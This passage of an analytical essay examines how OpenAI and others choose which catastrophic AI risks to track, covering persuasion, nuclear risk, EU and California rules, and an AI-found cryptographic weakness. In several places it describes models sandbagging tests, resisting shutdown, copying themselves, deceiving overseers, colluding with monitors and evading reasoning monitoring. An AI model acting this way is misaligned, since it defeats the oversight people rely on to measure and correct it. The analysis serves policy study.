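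| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once the process has begun | A slow harm that people can notice and correct |

OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline for its "net new" test. A fixed date matters because AI improves in small steps. Suppose each of ten successive models makes some kind of attack 10% easier than its predecessor did. Each step looks small, but the tenth model makes the attack about 2.6 times as easy as it was at the start.

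None of the five tests measures how likely the harm is. A pathway can be plausible in OpenAI's sense and still be very improbable, so the framework has no equivalent of the 1 in 100,000 cut-off in the UK's classified assessment. This means OpenAI doesn't have to invent probabilities for events that have never happened, but a harm can fail the severity test even when its expected loss is larger than that of a harm that passes. For example, a $50 billion harm with a 50% chance of happening fails with an expected loss of $25 billion, while a $500 billion harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance passes with an expected loss of $500 million.

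### Biological weapons, self-copying AI and persuasion

Biological weapons pass all five tests fairly easily. A model could guide a novice through the laboratory work of making a known pathogen, which could then cause an outbreak. OpenAI measures this ability with expert-written questions about five stages of the process, from the first idea to release, and also checks whether a model can use tools for tasks such as ordering materials online. An outbreak could kill thousands, and OpenAI warns that a new agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions. Models add to the risk that existed in 2021, when a novice could not get an expert's patient help from a search engine. The harm would also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

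OpenAI defines autonomous replication as the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. In 2023 it tracked this ability as part of a broader category called "model autonomy". The 2025 version of its framework splits that category into three. AI self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while autonomous replication moved to the research list along with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said its accounts of how these two abilities would lead to harm were not yet mature enough for tracking, but it did not say which of the five tests the abilities failed.

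The demotion looks less drastic given the definition, which excludes any model that relies on a tracked capability. For example, a model that hacked its way out of a data centre would come under cybersecurity. The definition therefore covers only a model that survives and does severe damage without advanced hacking, weapons knowledge or the ability to improve itself, and it is reasonable to worry less about such a model.

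Still, OpenAI gave up useful evidence by not tracking autonomous replication, because a company that tracked this ability would test for it in every major model. Whether evaluators would find much the same ability was the best shared crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. If OpenAI does find the ability, it plans to make autonomous replication a tracked category. It would then have to set thresholds and design safeguards after a model with the ability already existed.

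OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. In 2023 it had tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it believes many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that it judged the risks not to fit its criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm.

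Persuasion is no longer one of the risks that can hold up an OpenAI release, but the company still polices it afterwards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) points to OpenAI's restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, its written rules for how models should behave, and its investigations of covert influence operations. The company also supports technical standards and state laws for labelling AI-generated content.

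Whether AI-driven political manipulation fails the tests depends on how people count the harm. A model that helped to steal a national election might cause no deaths and no measurable economic damage, so it would fail the severity test, although many people would think it worse than a costly cyber attack. The "net new" test is harder to judge. Propaganda is very old, but holding private conversations with ten million voters at almost no cost would be new, and OpenAI's wording allows for differences in scale and cost. On the last test, people can correct a false rumour, but rerunning an election is much harder.

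Others who applied similar criteria kept persuasion on their lists, including Karnofsky, who made it one of his six tripwires. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI about five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the company would cover harmful manipulation, among other additions. It defined this as misusing a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies' lists otherwise overlap heavily, since Google DeepMind also treats weapons, cyber attacks and AI research as dangerous capabilities. The companies had access to much the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions about persuasion in the same year, which suggests that the choice depended more on what each counts as severe than on what the models could do.

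OpenAI has kept its placements through considerable upheaval. When it published its legal compliance document in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it promised a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, but in September it used the framework's thresholds to rate Astra. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

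### Risks that nobody can test for yet

It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable before setting a threshold for it, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. But requiring measurability for the main list can demote a risk because the tests for it are poor, even if the danger is large.

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list in 2025. The company explained that building a working weapon takes classified knowledge, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The physical barriers suggest that AI adds little danger, but the secrecy suggests only that OpenAI can't assess the danger itself, while a government with the right clearances could. OpenAI does at least plan to work with US officials on the question, and it published its reasons,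 whereas Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its policy without explaining why.

The measurability test has a further problem with any ability that interferes with measurement. Two of the five research categories are of this kind:

| Research category | What the model could do | OpenAI's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model also reaches a tracked threshold |
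| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests from how it performs in real use | Find ways to draw out its true ability, or assume a cautious upper limit |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and cause severe harm | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it, or sabotage safety code | Require safeguards that withstand this, if the model also reaches a tracked threshold |
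| Nuclear and radiological | Give substantial help to someone seeking such a weapon | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

A model that is good at sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, will tend to hide that ability when tested for it. As the model gets better at sandbagging, the evidence that it has the ability gets weaker, and the condition for tracking becomes harder to satisfy. OpenAI's fallback of assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to catch the model sandbagging. But testers need some reason to suspect sandbagging before they would use this fallback.

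Two of the planned responses also apply only once a model has reached a threshold in a tracked category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), as opposed to misuse by people. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would therefore not trigger them. A model needs some hacking skill to break through its restrictions, which may justify this choice, but it could also get past them by persuading an employee, and persuasion is no longer a tracked category.

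The plausibility test has the weakness that critics found in RAND's study of extinction. OpenAI can consider a pathway only if someone has already thought of it. OpenAI's original 2023 framework had five elements, including a continuing search for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version identifies risks through a "holistic" assessment that draws on internal research, academics, industry bodies and the US government, and it has no separate element for unknown risks. The same people may well be doing the same search, but outsiders no longer have a stated commitment to ask about.

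A risk has to meet all five conditions to be tracked, so a single mistake can keep a qualifying risk off the list. Suppose a risk does meet all five, and OpenAI's staff have a 90% chance of judging each condition correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will put the risk on the list only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A more forgiving rule would be to track any risk that clearly meets four conditions and might meet the fifth.

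The final test also excludes slow harms, on the reasonable assumption that people will have time to respond to them. RAND's Boudreaux described a loss of human agency that people might experience as a series of conveniences, and it's not obvious when anyone would respond to that. OpenAI's wording does cover harms that become inevitable because no remedy exists, but a slow harm may look correctable for years before it turns out to be irreversible. The UK government also separates slow risks from sudden ones, but it publishes an analysis of the slow ones.

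### The case for a short list

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Each tracked category needs an account of how the harm would happen, a set of automated tests, occasional deeper studies, two thresholds, and safeguards that somebody has tried to break. A company with 60 specialists for this work could assign 20 to each of three categories. If it tracked all 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, it would have two or three people for each, and a single laboratory trial would keep them busy for months.

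The biology and cybersecurity entries on OpenAI's short list led the company to strengthen its safeguards and to delay parts of Astra's development. A longer list might have looked more responsible but achieved less, because building a good test for a risk takes much longer than adding the risk to a list.

The research list is a reasonable answer to the worry about risks left off the tracked list. For each entry, OpenAI has committed to develop its account of the threat, improve how it measures the threat, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, receives the results and can recommend changes to the framework. This is real monitoring because it takes effort, gathers evidence, and can lead OpenAI to move a scenario up to the tracked list.

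How good the monitoring is depends on details that OpenAI left open. It promises to review the research categories "periodically", without giving an interval, and doesn't say what evidence would move one to the tracked list. There are signs that OpenAI is doing the monitoring. In September 2026, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. But OpenAI also draws up the list, runs the tests, decides which categories to track and pays for the safeguards that tracking a category would require. Its leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, although a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

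### Lists that a company can't shorten

Laws and official codes now set minimum lists. In Europe, this takes the form of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a developer that signs the code has to assess four "systemic" risks, whatever it thinks of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
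- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation.

The developer also has to look for other risks. It lists ways its model could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using research, records of incidents and information from EU bodies. It then decides which of these risks are systemic, based mainly on whether they come from the most advanced capabilities, would have a significant impact in the EU and could spread widely. It also considers how quickly the harm would develop and how hard it would be to reverse. OpenAI's own framework excludes a harm that is slow and reversible, whereas under the code those features only make it less likely to count as systemic.

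California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act works from a definition of catastrophic risk with two parts. The first is the size of the harm: a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The second is how the harm comes about. The model must do one of three things:

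- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyber attack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's severity threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An accident that killed 500 people would meet it, but OpenAI's framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The financial threshold is also hundreds of times lower. However, the second part of the definition narrows the act, because it excludes harm of any size that comes about in a way it doesn't list.

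OpenAI responded to both sets of rules in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance. It covers the EU code's four risks, including the two that OpenAI's own framework had removed or partly demoted. Harmful manipulation is included again, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The EU code must be the reason, since manipulation is not one of California's three routes. Loss of control now has its own heading, and its definition combines the European concern about models that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down with California's list of crimes.

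The two additions differ substantially. For loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers. A first-tier model can complete complex tasks but is deceptive only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it. A second-tier model does the work of a human expert and can reliably evade many forms of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, operates alone for long periods, and can acquire resources while people actively try to stop it. That last ability reintroduces much of what OpenAI had moved to its research list as autonomous replication.

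OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and the third will be awkward to use. Part of its definition is that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out the model's evasion of human control, so testers can't wait to observe the evasion. They would have to instruct a model to hide something and see whether colleagues who don't know what it is can find it. Such a test can show that a model can hide things when told to, but not whether it does so unprompted.

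OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing before release. There is a fair argument for monitoring, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, timing and an audience, which testers can't see by questioning a model in isolation. But OpenAI was already doing something close to this when persuasion was off its list. The code required the company to name the risk and explain its approach publicly, and so far it seems to have changed little else.

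The open-ended part of the European exercise has had even less visible effect. OpenAI's legal framework covers only the four risks that the code names. Perhaps no fifth risk deserves a place, or perhaps the company treated the minimum list as the whole list.

The legal framework improves on OpenAI's own in requiring the company to record why it accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, including the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. Anyone reviewing the decision later would then know which changes should prompt them to reconsider it.

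### Sorting by urgency and consequence

A list can only include a risk or leave it out. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which instead assigns each situation one of four responses based on urgency and consequence. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequence depends on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether people can reverse it.

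| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread consequences, possibly hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before deployment, and keep ways to take over, roll back or shut down |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review periodically | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Every situation in this table gets at least a periodic review, so none is dismissed. The scheme also doesn't require a risk to be measurable. One kind of risk, such as persuasion, can appear in several boxes. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, and the platform removed it after people reported it. A video like that calls for a quick response, while the gradual effect of AI companions and tutors on people's independent judgement calls for long-term monitoring. OpenAI's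 decision to drop persuasion covered both kinds of risk.

The different approaches would treat the same risks as follows. The last column applies the conference's scheme to each risk.

| Risk | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI's legal framework | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Test before deployment |
| Autonomous replication | Research category | Partly covered by loss of control | Test before deployment |
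| Persuasion | Removed in 2025 | Named, but without tiers | Quick response to fakes, long-term monitoring of gradual effects |

The World Internet Conference's scheme sets no numerical thresholds, so two officials could classify the same risk differently without breaking a rule. It excludes all military uses of AI, including AI in nuclear command systems. Because it counts harm already occurring, it will favour risks that make the news. The conference's figures show about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in media reports in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026, though the conference warns that growing coverage is not the same as growing harm. A severe loss of control would have no such record, and could count as urgent only because people would have so little time to intervene. The scheme does include it among the risks that need safeguards in advance,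 and the conference wants developers to approach superintelligent AI cautiously until they can show that it is safe and controllable.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 is a good test of all these lists because it doesn't closely resemble any of the standard scenarios. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies reported that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said that the public faced no immediate threat.

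According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance.

Cybersecurity appears on every list and is the obvious heading for mathematical weaknesses in algorithms, but OpenAI's "critical" threshold for it concerns attacks on well-protected computer systems. To test Astra against this threshold, OpenAI's experts had it attack a web browser and an operating system. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of the browser's protective "sandbox" and, in a separate exercise, went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the computer. These are flaws in particular programs, which the maker can usually fix with an update. A mathematical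 weakness affects every product that uses the same algorithm, and the algorithm has to be replaced in all of them. A model could be very good at finding such weaknesses without being able to break into anything, and tests on browsers wouldn't reveal that skill.

A 2025 proposal to add "breaking cryptography" as a tracked category would have had a decent case on four of the five tests. The pathway to harm is fairly clear, and the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody is publicly known to have found these cryptographic weaknesses with the tools of 2021. Changing the algorithm later also does not protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded.

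The proposal might have failed on measurability. The direct test is to ask a model to break an unbroken algorithm. If it fails, testers learn little about the next model, and if it succeeds, they have to keep a dangerous method secret. They could use old algorithms that people have already broken, but the model's training data may include the solutions. Deliberately weakened versions of current algorithms would be a better test, though still a rough one.

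The EU code's category is broad enough to cover the weakness, since OpenAI describes it as including anything that significantly increases the potential impact of offensive cyber operations. California's definition is narrower and covers an AI system that uses such a weakness in its own attack without human oversight. If a criminal learned of the weakness from a model and used it to steal $2 billion, the theft would not clearly fit any of the act's three routes, because a person would have carried out the attack. Under the conference's scheme, the weakness would start in the box for long-term monitoring and early adjustment, and would move to the more urgent box as soon as a practical attack looked close.

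So published categories covered the discovery in general terms, but none of the thresholds described it. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the discovery came from a test for a listed risk or from freer exploration. Either way, the important thing was that people were examining powerful models before release and knew whom to tell. Two companies made the discovery independently, so a third developer could do the same and might not tell anyone.

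The response was quick for a change of this kind. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer "post-quantum" standards, and both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. Cryptographers had developed those standards for a different threat, the possibility that quantum computers might one day break the existing algorithms. The companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. If governments had dismissed quantum computers as too remote to prepare for, no replacement would have been ready.
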